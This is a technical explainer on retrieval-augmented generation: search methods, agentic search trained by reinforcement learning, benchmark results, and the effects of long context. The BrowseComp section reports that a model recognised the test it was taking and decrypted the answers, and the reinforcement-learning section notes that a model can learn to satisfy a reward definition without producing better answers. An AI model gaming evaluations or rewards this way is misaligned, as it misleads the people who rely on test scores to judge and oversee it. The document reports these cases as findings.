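*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) describes λ (lambda) as controlling how much the neighbours count. Suppose the model alone gives "16", the old figure, a probability of 0.6 and "20", the new one, a probability of 0.1, while the neighbours give them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives 0.50 for 16 and 0.275 for 20, so the old figure is still more likely. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.45, so the new figure is more likely. The right setting depends on whether the weights or the store is more reliable on the topic, which a single fixed λ can't reflect.

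On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, this lowered perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally probable words. The model needed no further training, and the store held only text on which it had already trained, so retrieval evidently helps even with familiar text. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect with passages placed in the prompt, where text from the model's own training data gave 72–92% of the gain from new text. But the neighbours in kNN-LM only change the probabilities of the next word, so they can't show the model that one policy postdates another. The method also requires the model's internal vectors and its full next-word probabilities.

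The last method, which Su, Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025 as parametric RAG, turns documents into weights. For each document, they trained a small set of weight adjustments in advance, using rewritten versions of the document and questions about it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant documents, adds their adjustments to the model, generates the answer and then removes the adjustments. The prompt stays short, but every document needs its own training run. The method searches a replaceable collection, as other RAG methods do, but it changes θ while generating each answer, so whether it counts as RAG depends on the definition.

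| Where the text enters | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all passages | Most current systems | The ability to send text |
| Separate runs, then an average | RAG-Sequence | The probabilities of whole answers |
| Separate encodings | Fusion-in-Decoder | The weights, and fine-tuning |
| Cross-attention | RETRO | The weights, and training of new layers |
| Output probabilities | kNN-LM | Internal vectors and next-word probabilities |
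| Temporary weight changes | Parametric RAG | The weights, and training for each document |

The leading commercial models are closed, which largely explains why the first row became the default. Million-token contexts have also weakened the computational argument for encoding passages separately, which made it possible to use a hundred short passages in 2020. A hundred passages of 250 tokens now take up only 2.5% of such a context.

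### Preparing the query

The systems described so far search once, using the user's own words, and then answer. Tang and colleagues divide RAG systems into pipelines, where the designer fixes the order of the steps beforehand, and agents, where the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

Before searching, a pipeline may check whether a search is needed. The simplest check is to ask the model whether it can answer correctly without one, but models judge this badly. Rowen instead asks the question in several forms and languages, and asks other models too, then searches if the answers disagree. That wouldn't protect the employee in the leave example, because a model that learned the old figure from years of careers pages may well answer "16" every time, and the system wouldn't search. Adaptive-RAG trains a classifier to sort questions into those that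 need no search, one search or several.

The pipeline can also rewrite the question. If an employee asks, "We're expecting in March, how long can I be off?", a rewriting model might turn that into "parental leave duration". Tang and colleagues report that rewriting helps most where questions and documents differ most in wording. The pipeline can also split complex questions, turning a comparison between the Berlin and Madrid offices into two searches.

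HyDE has a language model make up an answer and searches with that, because documents resemble answers more than they resemble questions. The made-up answer can be useful even if it is false, but in the leave example it could do harm. If the model drafts "Employees receive 16 weeks of parental leave", the draft is closer to the old policy than the question was. In a keyword search, "16" would add to the old policy's score, whereas neither policy's number counted when the search used only the question.

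Tang and colleagues note that such systems can't detect their own errors. The only sign of a badly rewritten query is a somewhat worse answer, and finding out whether another query would have done better requires running it too.

### Search as a loop

Agentic search lets the model see some results before it settles on the next query. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, describe an agent that keeps sending queries to a retriever and receiving results until it reaches an answer. One turn of the loop has four parts:

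1. The model writes some reasoning about what it still needs to find out.
2. It writes a query in an agreed format. The software around the model recognises the format, stops the generation and runs the search.
3. The software adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. In many systems it can also ask for a whole page.
4. The model either writes another query or gives its answer.

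When the model runs its own searches, the context grows as it works. In RAG notation, if c_t is the context at turn t, the model draws a query from p_θ(· | x, c_t), then adds its reasoning, the query and the results to c_t to form c_{t+1}. The same fixed weights produce the reasoning, the query and the decision to stop. Errors accumulate in the context, since a wrong assumption made in the second turn is still there in the tenth.

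With the two leave policies in its context, an agent may write that they conflict, search for "parental leave change September 2026" and find the announcement that resolves the conflict. A fixed pipeline with one search can't follow up this way. But an agent may also accept the first figure it finds and stop, so the result depends heavily on how it learned to search.

FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), needed no training and used a rule to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a probability below a set threshold, the system uses the draft as a query, usually without the low-probability words, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its context. Searching when the model is unsure is sensible, but a sentence that is confident and wrong triggers no search, so an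 error such as "16 weeks" could remain uncorrected.

In the same year, Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model, Self-RAG, to signal when to search by writing special markers in its text. One marker triggers a search, and others grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written and how useful the answer is. To get training data, they collected these judgements from GPT-4, trained a smaller model to imitate them, and used that model to insert markers into a large set of texts. Self-RAG therefore learned to search where another model had judged a search appropriate, and its training did not test whether the search led to a better answer.

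### Learning to search from the final answer

Search-R1, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model could reason, search and read repeatedly, up to a limit. The reward was 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if not.

GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues tested, has the model attempt each question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards, which only changes the scale. It then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in above-average attempts and lowers it in the others. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved text from this step because the model didn't write it.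 The table shows four made-up attempts at the parental-leave question.

| Searches | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "office holiday calendar", then "parental leave 2026" | 20 | 1 | +0.5 |
| "parental leave 2026", then misreads the result | 16 | 0 | −0.5 |
| None, guesses | 20 | 1 | +0.5 |
| "parental leave", finds only the old policy | 16 | 0 | −0.5 |

The pointless search for the holiday calendar gets the same credit as the search that found the policy. The good query "parental leave 2026" is rewarded in the first attempt but punished in the second because of a later mistake. The lucky guess is also rewarded, which teaches the model to skip searching.

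Over many thousands of attempts, good queries appear more often in successful ones, so on average the reward favors them, but this signal gets noisier as the number of searches per attempt grows. The original RAG training didn't have this problem, because its formula gave every passage a weight and could assign the new policy 92% of the credit. An agent's reward has no such breakdown. Researchers could measure the value of a single search by continuing many times from the same point, with and without it, and comparing the success rates, but that multiplies the compute needed for training. Rewarding individual searches directly takes less compute, but someone has to define a good search, and the model will learn to meet that definition whether or not its answers improve.

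Live web searches are slow, cost money and run into usage limits, and Chen and colleagues report that one attempt can take hundreds of searches. Search-R1 avoided these problems by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. *DR Tulu 2* builds a practice environment for each subject. An agent uses a collection of documents to write questions and a way of checking the answers, and the researchers add web pages that someone working on those questions would probably search for. In their comparison, this reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Agents trained this way did as well on the live web as agents trained on it. The resulting model has only 4 billion weights but beat the other open research agents on nine of ten tests.

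### How well current models search

BrowseComp tests web search by asking for facts that are hard to find. Its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model can come across them while searching. This contamination is common, but Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing so takes considerable skill, but a correct answer obtained this way does not show that the model can find the fact by searching.

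Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, argues in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that BrowseComp rewards memorised knowledge and leaked answers more than search. It announced its own Web Search Index on 2 October 2026. Experts wrote the tasks, which come from law and finance and are kept private to prevent leaks. Vals AI changes only the search tool, keeps the model and surrounding software fixed, and scores the agent's final answer, so any consistent difference must come from the tool. A training reward doesn't provide this controlled comparison, but the comparison applies to the tool as a whole and doesn't show which individual searches mattered. A tool that suits the chosen model might also do worse with another. Four search companies, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, are partners in the index, although Vals AI runs the tests itself.

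*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents on 220 investment research questions. Experts listed about 52 criteria for a good answer to each question, and three language models voted on whether an answer met each one. The scores below are the average share of criteria met by the three models that were tested twice, once with their built-in web search and once with six tools that included company filings, market prices and a calculator.

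| Model | Web search only | Six finance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the software around a model affects the results more than the model does. That is true of GPT 5.5, whose score doubled with better tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from them. The highest score, 56.0%, went to a system from Samaya AI, the company that made the test. That system uses its own models, document index and tools, so its lead can't be attributed to the tools alone.

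Among models with the six tools, Claude Fable 5 came first with 49.2%. It made 16.6 tool calls per question, while GPT 5.6 Sol made 46.3 and scored 46.8%, so making more calls doesn't indicate better searching. More reasoning replaced some of Kimi K3's searching, and at its highest reasoning setting it made 19.6 calls instead of 26.7, cost less and scored higher. The four agents that Zhang and colleagues followed in detail all started mainly with searches, which made up at least 80% of their early calls, then mostly read pages, and used the calculator towards the end. Newer models have since appeared, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on a different set of finance tasks, Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, in November 2026 with 69.47%.

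The agents didn't always search before they opened a page. Of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7% were on websites that had not come up in any earlier search on the same question, so the addresses must have come from the model's parametric knowledge. The share was about half that for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and below 5% for all the other models. Many of these addresses were on obvious sites to check, such as the US securities regulator's archive of company filings. They failed considerably more often than addresses found by searching, either because the model had made up the page or because the site blocks automated visitors. Each failure uses up tokens and leaves an error message in the context.

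The figure probably underestimates how often models supply addresses from memory, because Zhang and colleagues compared only websites, not full addresses. An invented page on a site that had already appeared in a search would count as found by searching. It is also unclear whether the habit does much harm overall, since the model with the highest share of such addresses also had the best score on the same tools. Going straight to a familiar archive saves a search when the address is right. Running the same questions with those addresses disallowed would show whether the saved searches are worth the failures.

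## How much retrieval improves answers, compared with no retrieval, retraining and longer prompts

In 2020, retrieval allowed a small model to beat a much larger one on the Natural Questions benchmark. The RAG system of Lewis and colleagues, whose generator had 400 million weights, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. Google's T5, with 11 billion weights, answered closed-book, meaning from its parametric knowledge alone, and scored 34.5%, or 36.6% after extra training aimed at recalling facts. On WebQuestions the two systems scored almost the same, 45.2% for RAG and 44.7% for T5 with the extra training.

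Later systems also showed, at a larger scale, that a searchable collection could replace weights. RETRO, which searches a database while it writes, has one twenty-fifth as many weights as GPT-3 but predicted varied text about as well. In 2022, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues presented Atlas, a retrieval system with 11 billion weights. After training on 64 examples, it correctly answered about 42% of Natural Questions, 3 percentage points more than a model with 540 billion weights and no retrieval. These results don't show how much retrieval adds to a model that is already large.

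### Repairs and damage

Adding passages to a prompt can correct a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval then repairs a share r of its wrong answers and damages a share d of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − k) × r − k × d

In the parental-leave example, the model's own answer of 16 weeks is already outdated, so retrieval can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. But suppose a model already gets 90% of a test right. If retrieval corrects a fifth of the wrong answers, the score rises by 2 points, but that gain disappears if retrieval also makes about 2.2% of the right answers wrong.

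*RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect of retrieval for seven models on six tests. The passages came from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens covering ten kinds of source, including Wikipedia, medical abstracts, computer code and web pages, and each prompt contained the top five. The table gives accuracy on two parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

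| Model | STEM, no retrieval | STEM, retrieval | Social sciences, no retrieval | Social sciences, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.8% | 47.7% | 54.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.3% | 67.0% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 69.9% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.5% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.6% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
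| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that retrieval mainly helps smaller models. The table suggests that size matters mostly because larger models have learned more in training. Qwen3 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B but gained much less from retrieval, and its STEM score without retrieval was 18 points higher.

The large models did benefit on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Searching all the sources raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 35% of its original value and more than tripled that of Qwen3 32B. Searching only Wikipedia also improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but searching only one of the other nine sources lowered it by 16% to 28%. Asking a language model to pick a source for each question often gave worse results than searching them all.

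Reranking 30 candidates to choose the best five added little. On SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4o's relative gain from 35% to 39%. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that better ranking alone is not enough.

MMLU is also a poor guide to what a company would gain from retrieval, because it tests public knowledge that appears throughout the training data. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) lists private information and real-time information among the cases that still call for RAG. For such questions, k is close to zero, however large the model is.

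### Passages that contain the answer

To tell whether a wrong answer comes from the search or from the generator, researchers put a passage known to contain the answer, called an oracle passage, directly in the prompt.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested four models of 360 million to 7 billion weights on questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Pandey first ran each model without passages and sorted the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. The table shows the results with passages from an ordinary dense search and with an oracle passage.

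| Model | Wrong alone: correct with search | Wrong alone: correct with oracle | Right alone: still correct with search | Right alone: still correct with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The smallest model got nothing right with either kind of passage. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions without passages, so for ordinary search the formula gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a loss of about 3 points. With oracle passages, it gains 4 points. Telling the 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, compared with 12.0% with the standard instruction and 19.5% with no passages.

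Pandey concludes that the bottleneck for small models is using retrieved text, not finding it. This is supported by the fact that retrieval made the models get wrong some questions they could already answer. The oracle result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an oracle passage was any passage containing the answer string, and the passages came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. If the answer is "London", a passage about a London football club would qualify even if it didn't help answer the question.

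The search results suggest that such accidental matches were common. Some passage contained the answer string for 75.6% of the questions, yet dense search found such a passage in its top 20 for only 22.9%. If most oracle passages had been about the question, the search should have found more of them. Pandey checked that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages hardly changed the results, but that wouldn't help if most of the passages were accidental matches. In that case, the 7-billion-parameter model may have been right when it declined to answer, which accounted for 24% of its failures. The scoring was also strict, and accepting partly matching and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

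### Small models and large ones

Small models know less, so they have more to gain from a passage. They are also worse at using it. Which effect wins depends on the measure, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens. They kept part of the same web text out of training and used it as the collection to search. For the loss on the correct answer, where lower is better, they fitted

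L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × N^−δ × (D/N)^−ζ × log(1 + aR)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection, all in billions. P is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the benefit of retrieval. When δ and ζ are positive, the benefit shrinks as the model grows and as it gets more training per weight, which happened on seven of the nine tests. Because of the logarithm, each addition to the collection helps less than the one before. In the median case, a collection with one token per model weight gave 91% of the largest benefit measured, and collections up to 20 times that size added little.

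The pattern reversed for accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where the larger, better-trained models gained more. An invented example shows how both can be true. A passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, which cuts its perplexity from 100 to 20, but the model still chooses a wrong answer with a probability of 30%. A larger model's probability for the right answer rises from 40% to 50%, while a wrong answer stays at 45%. Its perplexity falls only from 2.5 to 2, but its answer is now correct.

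This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that accuracy gains shrink with model size. But the largest model that Singh and colleagues trained is only about as big as the smallest one in *RAG in the Wild*. The benefit may well rise at first, as models become able to use a passage, and then fall as they need it less. No single experiment has covered the full range of sizes.

Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model lost accuracy with retrieval, while the Llama model of about the same size gained nearly 9 points on MMLU's STEM questions. The tests were very different. Pandey's model had to write the exact answer, and its dense search put the answer string in the top five passages for only 16.3% of questions. MMLU only requires a model to recognise the right option among four, and even a loosely related passage can help with that.

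### Answers that retrieval makes worse

Retrieval can improve answers on average while making many individual answers worse. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) measured this question by question in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, a study by Bloomberg and the University of Michigan. They tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with between 5 and 100 passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Their no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it.

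All the models scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly robust and advise that people can use RAG without worrying much about whether it is better than no RAG. That is generous, because a question that a model already gets wrong can't get worse. In the notation above, the score is 1 − kd, so a model that knows nothing would score 100%. Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, lost its correct answer on about 14% of all questions. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, this would be nearly one in four of its correct answers. Mistral Large beat o3-mini when neither used retrieval, but it did worse with retrieval than without, and o3-mini beat it when both used retrieval.

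The dependence on k also explains why the Llama model with 70 billion weights was, surprisingly, less robust than the one with 8 billion. The larger model answered more questions correctly without retrieval, so it had more correct answers to lose. If Mistral Large and o3-mini had kept every answer they got right without retrieval, each would have gained about 12 more points.

Cao and colleagues tested a remedy that partly worked. The model drafted an answer without passages, and the draft was then put in the prompt along with the passages. This protected correct answers but also seemed to lower the best accuracy a model could reach, presumably because it protected wrong answers too. Having the model select the relevant passages first did not make it more robust.

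### Web search in commercial models

OpenAI measured how often GPT-5, its main model of 2025, hallucinates (presents false claims as fact) with and without browsing. The tests covered long answers about concepts and objects (LongFact) and biographies (FActScore). The rates below are for the reasoning version and come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

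| Test | No web access | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Web access removed about a third of the errors on concepts and nearly three quarters of those in biographies, where the model made more errors without it. Real use is harder than these tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. Both models had web access, so the difference comes from how well each used it and what each already knew.

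OpenAI's 2026 figures are less useful for measuring the effect of retrieval. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that, on questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the new model hallucinates 26.8% less than earlier models with web access and 19.7% less without it. These percentages compare the new model with earlier ones, so they don't show how much web access itself reduces errors. If the earlier models had made errors in 10% of cases with the web and 20% without, the new model's rates would be 7.3% and 16.1%, a difference of almost 9 points. If the earlier rate had been 10% both ways, the difference would be less than one point. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares error rates in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, again without separating answers that used the web.

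In its GPT-5.3 announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that web results could make answers worse. It says the earlier model tended to rely too much on them, producing long lists of links and loosely connected information. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, that model gave one from the year before.

### Fine-tuning on the same facts

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on news too recent for the models' training data. Without either method, Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of multiple-choice questions about these events correctly. Fine-tuning on the articles raised this to 50.4%, and fine-tuning on several paraphrases of each article raised it to 58.8%. Retrieval raised it to 87.5%, though the researchers had generated the questions from the same articles, which made the search about as easy as it can be. Still,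 fine-tuning on a single version of each article added only 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that training on a sentence once or a few times is a poor way to teach a model a fact.

Retrieval does much worse on older public facts. *From Lookups to Lessons* compared methods on 38,627 questions, using a later version of Mistral 7B and BM25 search over Wikipedia text. The model had very probably seen that text in training. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights. ResMem, the paper's own method, is the separate memory module trained on retrieved text. Scores give the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

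| Method | General questions (average of three sets) | Rare facts (PopQA) | Combining facts (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0 | 22.0 | 17.6 |
| Retrieval | 24.5 | 22.7 | 18.5 |
| LoRA | 30.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| ResMem | 30.6 | 22.9 | 19.0 |

On the general questions, retrieval lowered accuracy by 5.4 points but improved perplexity from 11.1 to 10.0. The passages made the correct answer more probable, but the model more often wrote something else or didn't stop at the right place. Singh and colleagues found the same split between measures.

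To train ResMem, the software first runs the frozen model on a text with retrieved passages and stores its predictions for each next token. The memory module then learns what to add to the model's predictions without the passages so that they match the stored ones. The module has about 1.5 billion weights, roughly a fifth as many as the model it serves. In a test with one fixed setting, it corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 0.84 points, which is small for a training run over all of English Wikipedia. It did less damage than an earlier kind of memory, which tended to override correct answers because it had learned to give almost all the probability to one next token.

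Newer methods of writing a document into the weights recover much more. In *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the model generates questions that a document might help with and answers them with the document in its context. A copy of the model then learns to give the same answers without the document. Training changes only newly added weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention operations.

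The measure of success is the share of the document's benefit that survives when the document is gone:

(accuracy after training − accuracy before) / (accuracy with the document − accuracy before)

After 50 successive factual updates to a model with 14 billion weights, Cortex kept 88.9% of the benefit of supplying the information in the prompt, and 99.8% of the model's performance on unrelated tasks. AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing facts, kept about 23% and 96%. If a model answers 10% of questions about a document correctly without the document and 90% with it, keeping 88.9% of the benefit would mean answering about 81% correctly without the document in the prompt.

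This narrows the gap that Ovadia and colleagues found, but 50 facts is a tiny collection. Each policy change would also require training the model again, whereas a RAG system needs only a new file. Cortex trains the model to match its own behaviour with the document in view, so any misreading of the document also goes into the weights. The method looks most useful for stable knowledge that nearly every question needs, where a search would return the same few pages each time.

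### Putting the whole collection in the prompt

If the documents fit in the model's context, a user can skip the search and supply them all. This is possible for a handbook or a case file, but not for many larger collections. The version of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues searched, for example, has about 2.1 billion words, some 3,000 times what fits in GPT-6 Astra's context.

Zhuowan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, found that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave better answers on average with the full text than with retrieved passages. But for more than 60% of questions, the two methods produced identical answers. The researchers therefore gave the model retrieved passages first and supplied the full text only if the model classified the passages as insufficient. Accuracy stayed close to that with the full text, while the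 cost fell by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o. Both long-context models and search have improved since then.

A middle course is to retrieve many passages. In the Bloomberg and Michigan study, Cao and colleagues found that most models' overall accuracy kept rising as they added passages. They suggest adding more, up to the input limit, if the budget allows. They tested at most 100 passages out of 20 million, so their results support retrieving more passages but not supplying everything. As passages were added, some wrong answers became right and some right answers became wrong. Accuracy would have risen much more if each model had kept its best answer from any of the shorter lists.

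Retrieval and long prompts differ far more in cost than in accuracy. Filling GPT-6 Astra's input to its limit costs about $18.40 per question, while a hundred retrieved passages of 250 tokens cost 25 cents, not counting the search. Providers discount text that stays the same from one call to the next, which helps with a fixed collection, but the discount would have to be nearly 99% to make the costs equal. Including a 20,000-token handbook in full costs only 20 cents per question, so building a search system for it may not be worth the trouble or the risk of missing a passage.

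### A trial with law students

Benchmarks leave out the person who checks the answer and decides what to keep. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Where productivity rose significantly, the gains were about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

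The tools differed more in the errors that reached the finished work. Students with o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, such as cases that don't exist. Students with Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. Retrieval may explain the difference, since Vincent AI puts real legal sources in the context, but the trial can't isolate its effect. The two tools also use different models and instructions, and Vincent AI is designed for lawyers. A trial that gave both groups the same model and switched on search for only one would measure what retrieval contributes.

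## How the length of the input and irrelevant text affect what the model uses

Suppose the company's assistant receives 300 pages of personnel documents, with the new parental-leave policy on page 150. Compared with a prompt that contains only the policy, the relevant text is in the middle, the input is much longer, and many other pages look like the policy. Most tests of long inputs change all three at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether position, length or distractors (text that looks relevant but doesn't help) caused it.

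### The middle of the input

The best-known experiment, from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), tested how the position of relevant text affects a model's answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest search matches that did not. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list.

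Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only that passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages, with the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages. A version of the model with a longer context limit did no better on prompts short enough for both.

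Part of the problem may be that these models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they have processed every passage before they reach it. Liu and colleagues tested this with a list of 300 pairs of random identifiers, where the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. In the worst case GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 45.6% of the time, but it made no mistakes when the request appeared both before and after the list. But repeating the question barely helped with ordinary questions and passages.

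*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that stacked attention layers favour both ends of the input even before training, and that the first steps of training make the dip in the middle relatively deeper. Its conclusion that this U-shape is inevitable seems too strong. The smallest Llama 2 model that Liu and colleagues tested favoured only the end, and *HELMET* (2024) found that models given inputs of up to 128,000 tokens often did better when a fact was in the middle than when it was at the start.

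Recent models still show the U-shape, but it is shallow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 passages and 500 questions per language. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 points, or about ten questions, for GPT-5.2. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek V4 in Arabic. When the DeepSeek models wrote out their reasoning first, their accuracy hardly depended on position, though this takes more computation. Li and colleagues chose the irrelevant passages at random instead of picking close matches, which made the test easier than the original and may explain some of the improvement since 2023.

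Position probably matters even less in a working RAG system. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which position had only a marginal effect in realistic conditions, because misleading passages also end up in the positions the model favours.

### How attention spreads out

Length can hurt because a token's share of attention depends on how many others compete with it. Suppose the token that an attention head needs scores Δ (delta) higher than each of n competitors, which all have the same score. The softmax then gives it the share

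e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

| Competitors | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2% | 77% |

The needed token keeps half of the attention only if Δ equals the natural logarithm of n, which is 4.6 for 100 competitors and 9.2 for 10,000. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's share must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. They also measured the difference between each head's highest and lowest scores in two Gemma models reading a file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so a Δ of 5 is realistic, or even high, for a typical head.

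Real models can do much better than the first column suggests. They have many heads, and the widest score differences in the two Gemma models were 14.8 and 32.7. One head with a wide difference may be enough to pass the information on. Models also have many layers, so an early layer can mark a passage as relevant and later layers can give it higher scores. Most tokens in a long document also score too low to draw much attention away from the relevant passage. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that what matters is how many tokens score close to the top.

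Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the dilution directly. They trained a model with 600 million weights to identify which of 256 passages in its context answers a question. The right passage contributed 91% of the output of an important attention layer in tests with 500 passages, but 1% with 10,000 passages, or about a million tokens. The layer's output was still about two thirds as large as with 500 passages, but nearly all of it came from irrelevant passages.

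On questions from HotpotQA, the model's accuracy fell from 97% with 500 passages to 0.5% with 10,000. An embedding search built on the same base model fell only from 99% to 79.5%, so most of the questions were still answerable. Gollapudi and colleagues then trained a version that multiplies the attention scores by s × log n, where s is a tuned constant. This turns the share in the formula above into

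1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

which doesn't shrink as n grows, provided that sΔ is at least 1. Accuracy with 10,000 passages rose to 56.8%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 passages with the highest attention scores raised it to 78.5%, almost as high as the embedding search. Both changes reduce the competition for attention without changing the documents, so dilution very probably caused most of the failure in this model. A larger model trained on long inputs should be less vulnerable.

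### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems. With essays as filler and an input of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

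Blank spaces also lowered accuracy, though usually less than essays did. Du and colleagues then blocked all attention to the filler, so the model could use only the tokens that were in the short prompt. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 blocked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral 7B, long |
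|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because blocked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues connect the losses to training, which leaves models less prepared for some distances than for others. In another test, they put the spaces before the facts, so that the facts stood right next to the question however long the input was. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so longer inputs seem to do harm in at least one way besides putting the facts farther from the question.

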